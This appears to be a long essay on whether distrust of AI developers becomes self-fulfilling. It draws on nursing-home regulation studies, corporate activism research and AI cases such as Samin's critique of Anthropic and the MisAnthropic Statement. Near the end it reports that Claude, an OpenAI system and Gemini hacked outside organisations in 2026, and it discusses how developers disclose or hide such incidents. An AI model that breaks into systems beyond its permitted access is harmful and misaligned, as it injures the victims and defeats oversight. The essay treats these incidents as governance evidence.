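If suspicion lowers compliance, an organisation that met a suspicious inspector should do worse at its next inspection than a similar organisation that met a respectful one. The best field evidence comes from a study of 410 Australian nursing homes that began in the late 1980s. Researchers interviewed the director of each home and used government inspectors' records of how well it met official standards. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved after visits in which managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

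A companion paper by the same pair, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), looked at the inspectors' attitudes. "Reintegrative shaming" means condemning what people did while still treating them as respected members of the community. Stigmatising inspectors also condemn the failing, but treat the person as bad or irresponsible. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) gives the results for 331 homes that inspectors visited again two years later.

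| Inspectors' approach | Change in compliance after two years |
|---|---|
| Strong disapproval, with respect | Up 39% |
| Tolerance and understanding | Down, but by less than 39% |
| Strong disapproval, with stigma | Down by about 39% |

Compliance also fell under the tolerant inspectors, so the results don't support leniency. The inspectors who did best were strict. The book describes one in Chicago with a similar approach, who told the staff of a failing home that it was close to losing its full licence. Then he looked round the room and said they all seemed like nice people and he would hate to see that happen.

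The effect is surprisingly large for one inspection, as a referee remarked when the paper first came out. *Regulating Aged Care* responds that a good inspection sets off months of staff meetings, and that some homes cut their use of physical restraints by much more than 39% within a year of inspectors starting to confront managers about it. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because restraint was a single practice, and a regulator that presses everyone on one practice may well achieve more than one team's manner can across a whole set of standards.

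Tax enforcement offers weaker evidence in the same direction. In *‘Trust me, I’m the taxman’*, Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,301 people whom the authorities had accused of tax avoidance. She argues that threats can produce the opposite of what the authority wants, and that trust in its motives matters too. But a taxpayer angry about a bill may report both low trust and little willingness to pay, even if neither caused the other.

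There is little evidence on this from AI, because until autumn 2026 almost no outsider had the regular contact with a developer that an inspector has with a nursing home. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic come closest. Most critics never meet the people they write about, and in the Australian study respectful disapproval had no effect on homes that had no ties to the inspection team. The findings therefore apply better to evaluators who work inside a developer than to critics who write on forums.

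### Promises that earn no credit

A promise costs a developer some freedom. In return it may win the confidence of recruits, customers and officials. A developer that cares only about this return will make a promise when:

chance of being believed × value of being believed > cost of keeping the promise

Suppose a developer gains $50 million if people believe its safety promise, and keeping the promise costs $20 million. The promise is worth making if the chance of being believed is above 40%. If critics' scorn lowers that chance from 60% to 30%, the developer stops promising, and critics can then complain that it won't commit to anything. A developer that wants the safety work done for its own sake may promise anyway, so the effect should be strongest on half-hearted companies.

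If distrust confirms itself, developers will make fewer or vaguer promises after outsiders have dismissed earlier ones, including promises that the developers kept. None of the field studies tests this directly, and the best-known AI case doesn't fit it. Outsiders gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for its promise to pause, but the company dropped the promise anyway, and the public record contains little sign that disbelief influenced the decision.

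When critics are harsher on a broken promise than on one never made, a developer has reason to say less even if everyone believes it. This incentive could easily be mistaken for an effect of distrust, and critics can hardly remove it, because it comes from holding companies to their word. To show that distrust was the cause, someone would need to find a commitment that staff drafted and then abandoned because they expected nobody to believe it.

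### Silence for fear of looking hypocritical

People who distrust companies usually expect them to exaggerate their good conduct. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied firms that instead chose not to publicise an environmental certification they held. They interpret the silence as a way to avoid charges of hypocrisy, since a company that advertises one good deed invites people to compare it with the rest of its conduct.

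In a summary for the London School of Economics, Carlos and his co-author warn activists and policymakers that monitoring companies could stifle the practices it is meant to encourage. This goes further than saying that firms keep quiet about their certifications, because a firm that hides a certification still has it. Firms would drop the practice itself only if publicity was a large part of why they adopted it. Otherwise, their silence just leaves outsiders thinking worse of them than they deserve. The outsiders' distrust then confirms itself without making the firms less trustworthy.

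Among AI developers, Anthropic has the most to fear from charges of hypocrisy because it markets itself on safety. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement criticising OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman called deceptive and "on brand for Anthropic doublespeak". Anthropic still came second to OpenAI in the study of the White House commitments, which counted only public evidence. If fear of such attacks decided what Anthropic published, one would expect it to publish less than most other developers.

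This is some evidence against a large effect. It can't rule out a smaller one, since Anthropic might have published still more if it had expected a kinder reception. Outsiders can't check this, because only a company's staff know what they cut from the draft.

### Cautious people leave or stay away

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. Distrust could start the same process before an organisation gets worse. If critics persuade careful researchers that no decent person works for a certain developer, it will have to hire people who worry less.

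Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 employees would object to an unsafe launch. Half of those 300 leave, and only one in ten of their replacements would object. The number who would object falls to 165. Critics who called the company careless are now closer to the truth, although nobody who stayed has changed.

Many people have left AI companies, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Global News reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Seven months later, another researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

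The employees who left had watched their companies from the inside, and the reasons they gave concern what they saw there or feared for the world. Their departures may have made the companies less careful, but that doesn't make outsiders' distrust the cause. Measuring the effect of that distrust would require knowing who might have joined if the developer's reputation had been better, and people rarely announce that they didn't apply.

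Departures also don't silence everyone who remains. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A developer whose senior employees can say this publicly and keep their jobs has not yet lost the internal critics whose departure Hirschman worried about.

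### Critics who start rival companies

There is much better evidence from the AI industry that people who distrust a developer sometimes set up another one, a reaction that is rare elsewhere. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and looked likely to dominate the field. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped to found OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

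Some of OpenAI's staff then came to distrust it. Dario Amodei and his co-founders left and started Anthropic in 2021 because, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT Home, they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Musk, who had also turned against OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Three of the leading developers were therefore founded partly because someone had doubts about an earlier one.

Founding a rival can make the founders' doubts about a developer come true, because a developer with more competitors has less time to test each model. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that a year earlier, rumours had spread within OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders told staff to get one ready within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. If that account is right, people who had left OpenAI partly because they thought it released products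 too fast gave it a reason to release one faster, even though Anthropic was still holding Claude back.

Anthropic has long made the serious counterargument that a careful company at the frontier can set an example that others have to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Several developers published policies on catastrophic risk after Anthropic published its first. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have moved more slowly, but it would still have had a strong competitor in Google and might have moved just as fast, with fewer safety practices to copy. The founders' distrust clearly produced new companies and probably sped up the race, but it is much less certain that it made developers less careful overall.

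### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

The most detailed argument that this kind of distrust now sustains itself comes from Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), on 1 December 2026. In it, he argues that Anthropic has come to need its low opinion of its competitors, and of OpenAI in particular.

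Zarkesh argues that people at Anthropic have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He says Anthropic builds ever more capable models, which it says are dangerous, and justifies this largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. That justification would weaken if OpenAI turned out to be reasonably trustworthy. Zarkesh thinks individuals feel this too, because "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he didn't see how far his own reasoning had been motivated until he left.

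Zarkesh also points to evidence he thinks Anthropic has undervalued, OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses. These figures measure how badly a model predicts text, and so give a rough idea of how capable its basic training has made it. Developers normally guard them closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and because developers could use such figures to agree on how fast to advance. According to IT Home, he complained that an essay by Amodei gave the disclosure a single sentence, and wrote that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

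In the terms used here, Zarkesh describes distrust that is mainly self-confirming, because it leads Anthropic to discount good news about a rival. It would become self-fulfilling if OpenAI stopped making such disclosures because it got no credit for this one. Nothing public suggests this has happened.

Zarkesh had recent inside knowledge and is fair to his former employer, praising its alignment research, its work on regulation, its embedded evaluators and its training delay. He admits that OpenAI may favour a measure based on perplexity because it suits the company, and that the measure is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. But even without a rival's incentive to think badly of OpenAI, Anthropic would have reason to be wary of it, because OpenAI kept its superintelligence safety team short of the chips it had been promised and pressed departing staff not to criticise the company.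 According to IT Home, Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical grounds.

The argument from incentives also applies to others, though having an incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief wrong. Executives at OpenAI have a reason to dismiss Anthropic's concern for safety as marketing, because otherwise they would have to ask whether they should be doing more. Someone who gave up a job at Anthropic has a reason to conclude that leaving was right, and Zarkesh says that hundreds of later conversations strengthened his conviction.

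One sentence in one essay is weak evidence, since Amodei had other things to write about. A better test would be to give Anthropic's researchers descriptions of safety measures, with the company's name removed or with the names of OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped at random, and ask them to rate the value of each measure. If they rated the same measure lower when it was attributed to OpenAI, that would support Zarkesh's claim, though a slightly lower rating might be reasonable given OpenAI's history.

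### Scrutiny that improves conduct

All five of these reactions make distrust harmful. Companies may instead behave better when suspicious people are watching, and distrust would then partly remove its own cause, making f negative. If each unit of distrust improved conduct enough to remove 0.3 units of later distrust, the total would settle at about 0.77 instead of 1.43.

The Australian nursing homes also provide evidence for this. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai asked the 410 chief executives how likely inspectors were to catch a violation, and how likely and how severe punishment would be. Those who expected to get caught complied better on some of the measures, but expectations of punishment made no difference. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), which followed the homes over time, again found partial support for the effect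 of detection.

*Why openness with health inspectors pays* studied the same homes and found that honesty with inspectors helped them too. Inspectors treated secretive homes as problem facilities with something to hide, and secrecy was in fact a sign of a poor-quality home. Open homes gave inspectors the information they needed to help improve care. Where inspectors react this way, a manager who fears criticism has a reason to say more, which is the reverse of what Carlos and Lewis found.

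Activists have less access to companies than inspectors do and are usually more hostile, so they are a closer parallel to most AI critics. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. They counted the boycotts and the shareholder proposals on social issues that each firm faced, and checked whether the firm adopted either of two defensive measures: a regular report on its social responsibility, or a board committee to oversee it.

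Each additional challenge a firm faced raised its odds of starting a report the next year by about 16%, and its odds of creating a committee by about 26%. The estimate for reports is only borderline statistically significant, at a little under twice its standard error.

McDonnell and colleagues then asked whether the measures changed how firms treated later activists. They scored each firm from −1, if it asked the regulator for permission to exclude every shareholder proposal, to +1, if it agreed to every proposal without a vote. In 121 cases where a firm adopted a report or committee, they paired it with a similar firm that hadn't. The adopters gained 0.23 on this scale relative to their pairs, and most of the difference remained four years later.

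Their explanation is that a company may adopt a report or committee for show, but the report then gives activists facts to quote, and directors on the committee can expect blame if something goes wrong. Their example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted a factory code in 1999 after protests at more than 40 universities and carried out over 600 factory audits in the next five years. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) adds that McDonald's began replacing foam cups with paper ones within two years of a failed shareholder proposal.

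The firms without new measures became less receptive over the period, by about 0.15, so the adopters' own scores rose by only about 0.09. The measures seem to have done more to prevent a decline than to make firms more receptive. The adopters' ratings for social responsibility did not rise relative to those of the firms they were paired with. McDonnell and colleagues welcome this because it counts against the idea that the adopters had simply become more responsible in general, but it is disappointing for anyone hoping that pressure improves conduct. The ratings were missing for more than a quarter of the observations and the team filled the gaps with estimates, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

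AI developers have adopted many similar measures, such as safety policies, model cards and agreements with outside assessors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave critics precise wording to cite against the company, much as a social responsibility report does. xAI and Google also published their late model cards after criticism, though Google had said all along that it would publish its card, so critics can claim at most to have sped that up.

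In these cases, developers became more open under pressure. It is harder to establish that they also became safer, as it was with the firms in the American study.

### When poor conduct comes first

A third possibility is that distrust has little effect and merely follows bad behaviour. Braithwaite and Makkai found that inspectors were more distrustful of nursing homes that were already untrustworthy or at risk of slipping into poor care. Those homes might have done badly later whatever the inspectors thought of them.

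This can be misleading. Suppose 100 well-run homes will each meet 90% of the standards at their next inspection and 100 badly run ones will each meet 60%, whatever the inspectors do. The inspectors are good but imperfect judges, so they distrust 80 of the badly run homes and 20 of the well-run ones.

| | Well-run homes | Badly run homes | Average compliance at next inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors trusted the home | 80 | 20 | 84% |
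| Inspectors distrusted the home | 20 | 80 | 66% |

The distrusted homes do 18 percentage points worse, although distrust did nothing to them.

Braithwaite and Makkai reduced this problem by measuring how compliance changed between two inspections. In the example, no home changes, so their method would correctly find no effect. Random variation also strengthens their conclusion, because homes that score unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, and suspicious inspectors probably saw more of those homes. But an experienced inspector may notice that a home is getting worse before its score falls, perhaps because a good manager has just resigned. The inspector's distrust would then predict the decline without causing it.

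McDonnell and colleagues tried to account for reverse causation by predicting each firm's challenges from its earlier boycotts, proposals and human-rights problems. This helps only if those earlier events affect the firm's later decisions solely by attracting more challenges. A human-rights scandal could easily prompt a firm to set up a board committee even without attracting more challenges.

Activists also choose their targets partly by how firms behave. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists target both the most receptive and the most resistant firms, and tend to leave those in the middle alone. Critics of AI developers might likewise pursue one company because it behaves badly and another because it responds to them. A study that only compared how much criticism companies received with how well they behaved could then find no relationship, even if criticism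 strongly affected both companies.

### Data that would separate cause from effect

Randomly assigning inspectors to homes would solve most of the problem, because suspicious inspectors would then face the same mixture of good and bad homes as everyone else. Any later difference in compliance would come from the inspectors. Someone else would have to grade the homes the second time, since a suspicious inspector might also grade more harshly.

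Records of AI developers' decisions could show whether distrust influenced those decisions. Each company makes hundreds of relevant ones a year about what to publish, whom to hire and when to launch. Comparing whole companies would reveal little because there are fewer than a dozen leading developers, and researchers cannot randomly assign public critics to them.

| Possible effect | Evidence that distrust caused it | Evidence for another cause | Where to look |
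|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooperation with evaluators | Teams that draw a suspicious evaluator by lot later share less | Sharing doesn't depend on which evaluator a team drew | Logs of requests and replies |
| Fewer promises | Staff drop a draft because nobody would believe it | Staff drop it because the company might not keep it | Dated drafts and comments |
| Less disclosure | Editors cut creditable facts that might invite charges of hypocrisy | Editors cut only damaging facts | Reports before and after editing |
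| Fewer cautious staff | Candidates cite the developer's reputation | Candidates cite pay or what they learned at interview | Reasons for refusing offers |
| Faster launches | A launch moves forward on news of a distrustful rival | The date was already fixed | Internal schedules |

An embedded evaluator is well placed to collect some of this evidence, if the agreement with the developer allows it. People may misstate their reasons, even in private, so when they acted matters more than how they explain it. For example, an editor who removed a paragraph before a critic attacked can't have been reacting to the attack.

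Outsiders can run a rougher test by themselves. A scandal at one developer sometimes makes people suspicious of all developers, including those that had no part in it. A researcher could count the test results and incident reports that the uninvolved companies published in the six months before the scandal and compare them with the six months after. Since these companies' own conduct didn't cause the new suspicion, a fall in disclosure would suggest that distrust makes developers more secretive, and a rise would suggest that scrutiny makes them more open. The researcher would need several scandals to be confident, because any one might coincide with a new law or a major launch.

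## Choosing how to criticise a developer

Pressure makes some companies more open and others more guarded, and how critics apply it can influence which happens. Critics have to decide exactly what to criticise, whether to raise it privately first, whether to ask for a particular change, and whether to keep any access they have.

### An act, a policy or a character

A critic can fault an act, such as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. To do so, she needs only a record of what happened and a reason why it was wrong.

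Criticising a policy also requires an argument about what it will lead to. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* bases this argument on Amodei's own forecast. Amodei wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency rules and use what they learned to write stricter laws later. But he also thought powerful AI was one or two years away. That leaves governments very little time for the second step, a problem readers can see without doubting his sincerity.

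Calling a developer reckless or untrustworthy criticises its character and implicitly predicts most of what it will do next. To support that, a critic needs to show a pattern rather than one late report, and to say how many cases she looked at and how other developers did in similar ones. Critics who never go beyond single acts make the opposite mistake of missing the pattern.

The label can also draw objections from people who agree with the complaint. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka and a policy worker in Washington discussed how Conjecture, an AI company, had accused some people in AI safety of lying by hiding how worried they were. The policy worker agreed that such people made it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words.

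### Going public, naming a remedy and keeping access

Raising a problem privately lets the developer correct the critic's facts and fix a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, but it also lets the developer stall. People already relying on a false statement need to know soon. A sensible compromise is to send the developer the main factual claims with a short deadline, then publish whether or not it replies.

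A critic who names a remedy tells the developer what to do and lets everyone else check whether it has done it. In 2024, after Habryka publicly described Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements, the company said it would stop enforcing them. His charge was specific and the remedy was obvious. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that critics of a federal bill Anthropic had drafted also won a promise to revise the parts overriding state law. A critic who can't think of any change that would satisfy her may object to the company's existence, which is a legitimate position, but she should argue for it directly.

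Critics can give up access to a developer more easily than they can regain it. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior Anthropic researchers, publicly backed his account of the danger but stayed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

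Coxon can now speak freely, but what he knows will go out of date, while Hubinger and Marks will keep learning. Readers may wonder, though, what Hubinger and Marks leave out. People who stay can defend that choice more easily if they listed beforehand what would make them leave, especially if someone outside the company has a copy.

### Mikhail Samin's case against Anthropic

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published a post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. He addressed it mainly to Anthropic employees and people considering joining. The evidence is mixed on some of his charges, such as those about the supposed promise not to push the frontier and the unannounced changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. His main new material was about lobbying and governance.

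Samin contrasted what Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 with what Anthropic told California a year later. Amodei had asked for a law requiring tests and audits during training and requiring models to meet certain standards before release. In 2024 California's legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic asked for changes that would let the state sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It also opposed creating a state agency to set and enforce safety requirements. Its final letter to the governor was mildly favourable but did not formally endorse the bill.

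Samin concluded that Anthropic had tried to weaken the bill and then to kill it. An Anthropic employee replied that the first claim was complicated and the second false. He said the company had wanted to weaken a strong bill enough for it to pass, though the governor vetoed it anyway. The letters show that Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement than Amodei's testimony had suggested, but they don't show that it wanted no law.

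Samin pointed out that the public can't see an agreement with investors that might prevent the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from dismissing the chief executive. He also quoted a message in which Amodei admitted that the hope of future money from Gulf states could give them "some soft power" over the company. Other charges, including one about private lobbying in Europe, came from people he had good reason not to name, but readers can't check what they said.

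### Richard Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of some shady conduct and that somebody should be doing so. But he complained that Samin seemed to be trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what was going on there. "Untrustworthy" could mean worse than other AI developers, worse than companies in general or worse than a decent person, and Samin hadn't said which. Ngo thought good critics identify a standard of behaviour and compare the company with it. Without one, he wrote, the post mostly created a "miasma of distrust".

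Samin asked for examples, and Ngo listed six statements in which he couldn't tell evidence from inference. One was that Anthropic is now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI is. Both companies sell products, but Ngo wanted to know whether Samin knew anything about how they divided staff, computing power or executives' time.

While defending Red Queen Bio, Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Samin had also criticised Red Queen Bio, which had ties to OpenAI and whose founders were Ngo's friends. The shares are a reason to check Ngo's arguments, but it isn't obvious which way they would bias him here, because distrust of Anthropic might help OpenAI as a rival, while a habit of attacking developers could hurt all of them, including OpenAI.

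Samin replied that a conclusion can be blunt and still be true, and that he would correct any error people showed him. He did correct some, including a passage he had presented as the words of an Anthropic employee. When a reader pointed out that it was someone else's recollection of a private conversation, he removed it and apologised. Samin also rewrote Ngo's criticism so that it applied Ngo's standard to Ngo's own comment. Ngo conceded that his comment fell short of the standard in some ways, but argued that a long post with a strong headline needs more care than a comment that begins by admitting confusion. Ngo had also speculated about whether Samin's suspicion came from being Russian, which gave readers no information about Anthropic and which Samin called an attack on his ethnic origin.

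Other participants thought discussing motives was a distraction. Anthropic had acted against its own explicit statements, so people deciding whether to rely on its next promise could use that record without knowing what anyone had intended. They were right about forecasting, but their point doesn't answer Ngo, because a critic who ignores intent can still owe readers a standard for judging the developer. Since OpenAI has loosened similar promises, Anthropic's record alone gives a job applicant no reason to prefer OpenAI.

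One participant suspected that the real disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. A fairly careful company that breaks some promises may do a lot of good if catastrophe is unlikely, but if it is likely, the same company does harm by speeding up AI development, even if it never says anything false. Better evidence about broken promises wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Samin holds something close to the second view and asked Anthropic's staff to consider stopping work on more capable models.

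### Turning a broad charge into one that people can check

Samin wrote that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, had publicly lied about New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Clark had warned that large fines for technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Samin added that Clark would have known this was false, which was one of the six statements Ngo objected to. The same charge could take this form:

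| Part of the complaint | What the critic would write |
|---|---|
| Source | Clark's public post in 2025, and the text of the bill. It covered only developers spending over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, as its sponsor, Alex Bores, told Clark in reply. |
| Standard | A developer that comments on a safety bill should describe accurately whom the bill covers, and correct mistakes as publicly as it made them. |
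| Comparison | Bores complained that many lobbyists were calling the bill a burden on startups, so the mistake was common. Anthropic had more reason than most to get it right, since it says it wants such laws. |
| Inference | Clark gave readers a misleading idea of the bill's scope. This doesn't establish that he meant to. |
| Remedy | Clark posts a correction, and Anthropic publishes its written comments on future safety bills. |

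Clark could answer this by naming a smaller company that the bill would have covered, but he could do little about the charge of lying except deny it.

The narrower complaint is easier to defend but much less informative to a job applicant. To support a broader one, a critic could collect everything Anthropic has said publicly about safety bills over two years and count the factual errors. If she found ten and nine made the bills look worse than they were, chance would be a poor explanation, since ten tosses of a fair coin give at least nine heads only about 1% of the time. Such a result would establish a slant but wouldn't prove lying, because people check convenient claims less carefully than inconvenient ones. She could run the same count on OpenAI and Google.

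### The argument for treating developers as adversaries

Ngo worried that critics were too harsh, but a 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that most of them are too lenient. It calls on outsiders to fight the leading developers' control over what evaluators may examine and how the public interprets the results. According to the essay, a chief executive who sincerely believes that his company is the safest one to build superintelligence has every reason to win the race, and therefore to be as secretive as he can while appearing open. He would avoid outright fraud and prefer tactics he can defend if someone notices, such as limiting an outside test to questions the model will pass. He would be deterred if he believed that getting caught would do lasting damage, but it does little damage when friendly critics accept each explanation.

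The essay also argues that outsiders shouldn't trust a company because its researchers are likeable, just as a developer shouldn't conclude that a model is safe because it has a pleasant manner and has caused little harm so far. It recommends that evaluators refuse work in which the developer secretly sets the limits, and that critics give no credit for essays, vague statements of support or promises to do better.

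It lists actions that would earn a developer credit and estimates the chance that at least one leading developer will take each within a year. The estimates range from 1% for consistently supporting a law to pause AI development, conditional on an international agreement, to 60% for backing the AI Kill Switch Act, a more limited American bill. It puts the chance of one giving up any right to approve what evaluators publish at 10%. These are one person's guesses, but readers can check later whether the author was too pessimistic.

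The case for leniency is stronger than the essay acknowledges. Critics who know little about a company's daily work can easily mistake disorganisation for a deliberate tactic. Ngo pointed out that leaders deal with so many things at once that even broadly trustworthy ones will get some wrong. Another participant in the debate over Samin's post thought that safety advocates often hold strong but rather arbitrary views on what developers must never do, and that Anthropic's leaders had sometimes been right to ignore them. Developers can also withdraw voluntary cooperation, and the essay concedes that disproportionate attacks on the more open companies could make them less open.

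Whether a developer reports its own incidents depends partly on how much more harshly critics treat the ones it hides. Suppose critics do $10 million of damage to a developer's reputation when it reports an incident itself, and $30 million when outsiders discover one that it hid. If outsiders discover a quarter of hidden incidents, hiding one costs $7.5 million on average, so a developer that cares only about its reputation will hide it. Doubling the criticism in both cases raises the costs to $20 million and $15 million, and the developer still hides it. But if critics halve the damage only for incidents that developers report themselves, reporting costs $5 million, which is less than the cost of hiding. Raising the damage for discovered hidden incidents above $40 million would also make reporting cheaper than hiding.

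Developers' disclosures in 2026 differed in this way. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it didn't name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI disclosed that its AI was responsible. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. All three incidents deserve criticism, but a critic who is equally harsh about all three disclosures gives the next developer no reason to look for its own failures. Anthropic shouldn't get too much credit, though, because it made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, when outsiders were more likely to be looking.

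A critic can be adversarial about evidence without being hostile towards people. Just as an auditor asks every client for receipts, including the honest ones, a critic can insist on seeing the limits of every outside test without suggesting that anyone is lying.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter against the company. The letter accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, a technology the company warns could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must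 reject its attempt to amass power.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent initial signatories. CAIS's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, later put the total at over 1,000. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Samin also signed, as did the founder of PauseAI, the head of the Midas Project, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) quotes CAIS director Dan Hendrycks as saying the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

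Such a broad coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge, but its breadth limits what the signatories can ask for. People who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The signatories therefore criticise the company's character without proposing a change that would address their criticism.

The evidence for the individual charges varies. The charge about self-improving AI has good support from Anthropic's own documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in its share filing, in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed, told The National that the company was boasting about this "in private", but anyone can read a share filing. Anthropic may be reckless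 to pursue something it openly warns is dangerous, but it isn't hiding that it does so.

The word "quietly" is partly right, because Anthropic didn't point out some of its earlier changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. But according to Constantin, CAIS supports the charge with the February 2026 revision. Anthropic announced that revision and gave its reasons. On lobbying, CAIS cites Anthropic's efforts to weaken bills in California and New York. Calling those efforts "self-serving" is an inference about Anthropic's motives.

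Whether Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on the standard, as Ngo would point out. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter is a judgement of the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose panel graded Anthropic above its main rivals in July 2026. That grade is consistent with the letter, because the best of several companies can still be unsafe. But an investor who read only the letter might conclude that Anthropic's rivals were safer. The signatories answer that they are holding Anthropic to its own advertising, because it alone sells itself as the safe choice. CAIS's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), likewise presents the letter as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding.

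Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. Amodei announced the delay in training 12 days later, but there is no sign that he meant it as a reply. He had responded more fully to an earlier, itemised complaint. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done, including spending on computing power and abandoning its promise to pause, and Amodei answered at length, addressing some of them by number.

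Many people who worry about AI didn't sign. CAIS blames money and careers, and says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder". The funding claim is overstated, since Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy has long been among the field's largest funders, though he too invested early in Anthropic. The incentive to stay quiet is still real, and will grow now that Anthropic's founders can sell the shares they have pledged to give away. Many of the prominent signatories are professors of mathematics, law or philosophy, who don't need Anthropic's money but probably know less about the company than those who didn't sign.

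There are also good reasons not to sign. Mowshowitz thinks a developer can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires, and the letter makes that view hard to express. A signatory also has to endorse everything in it. If four independent charges each have an 80% chance of being fair, there is only a 41% chance that all of them are. Someone who is sure of only some of the charges might reasonably prefer to publish those separately.

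### Do extreme critics help moderate ones?

Some activists defend harsh tactics by arguing that they make other critics look reasonable. Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In AI, Stop AI may be one example. Its organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could draw attention to OpenAI's recklessness by sitting in front of its office gate.

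In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of outside donations to the main American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups' income rose as other parts of the movement became more radical, and he concluded that the radicals had made donors more willing to support the moderates. But riots, landmark laws and far more television coverage in the same years could each have increased donations too.

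Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 with two online experiments on 2,772 people. One was about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. In each experiment, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the movement varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

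A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed roughly 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The survey had no comparison group, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

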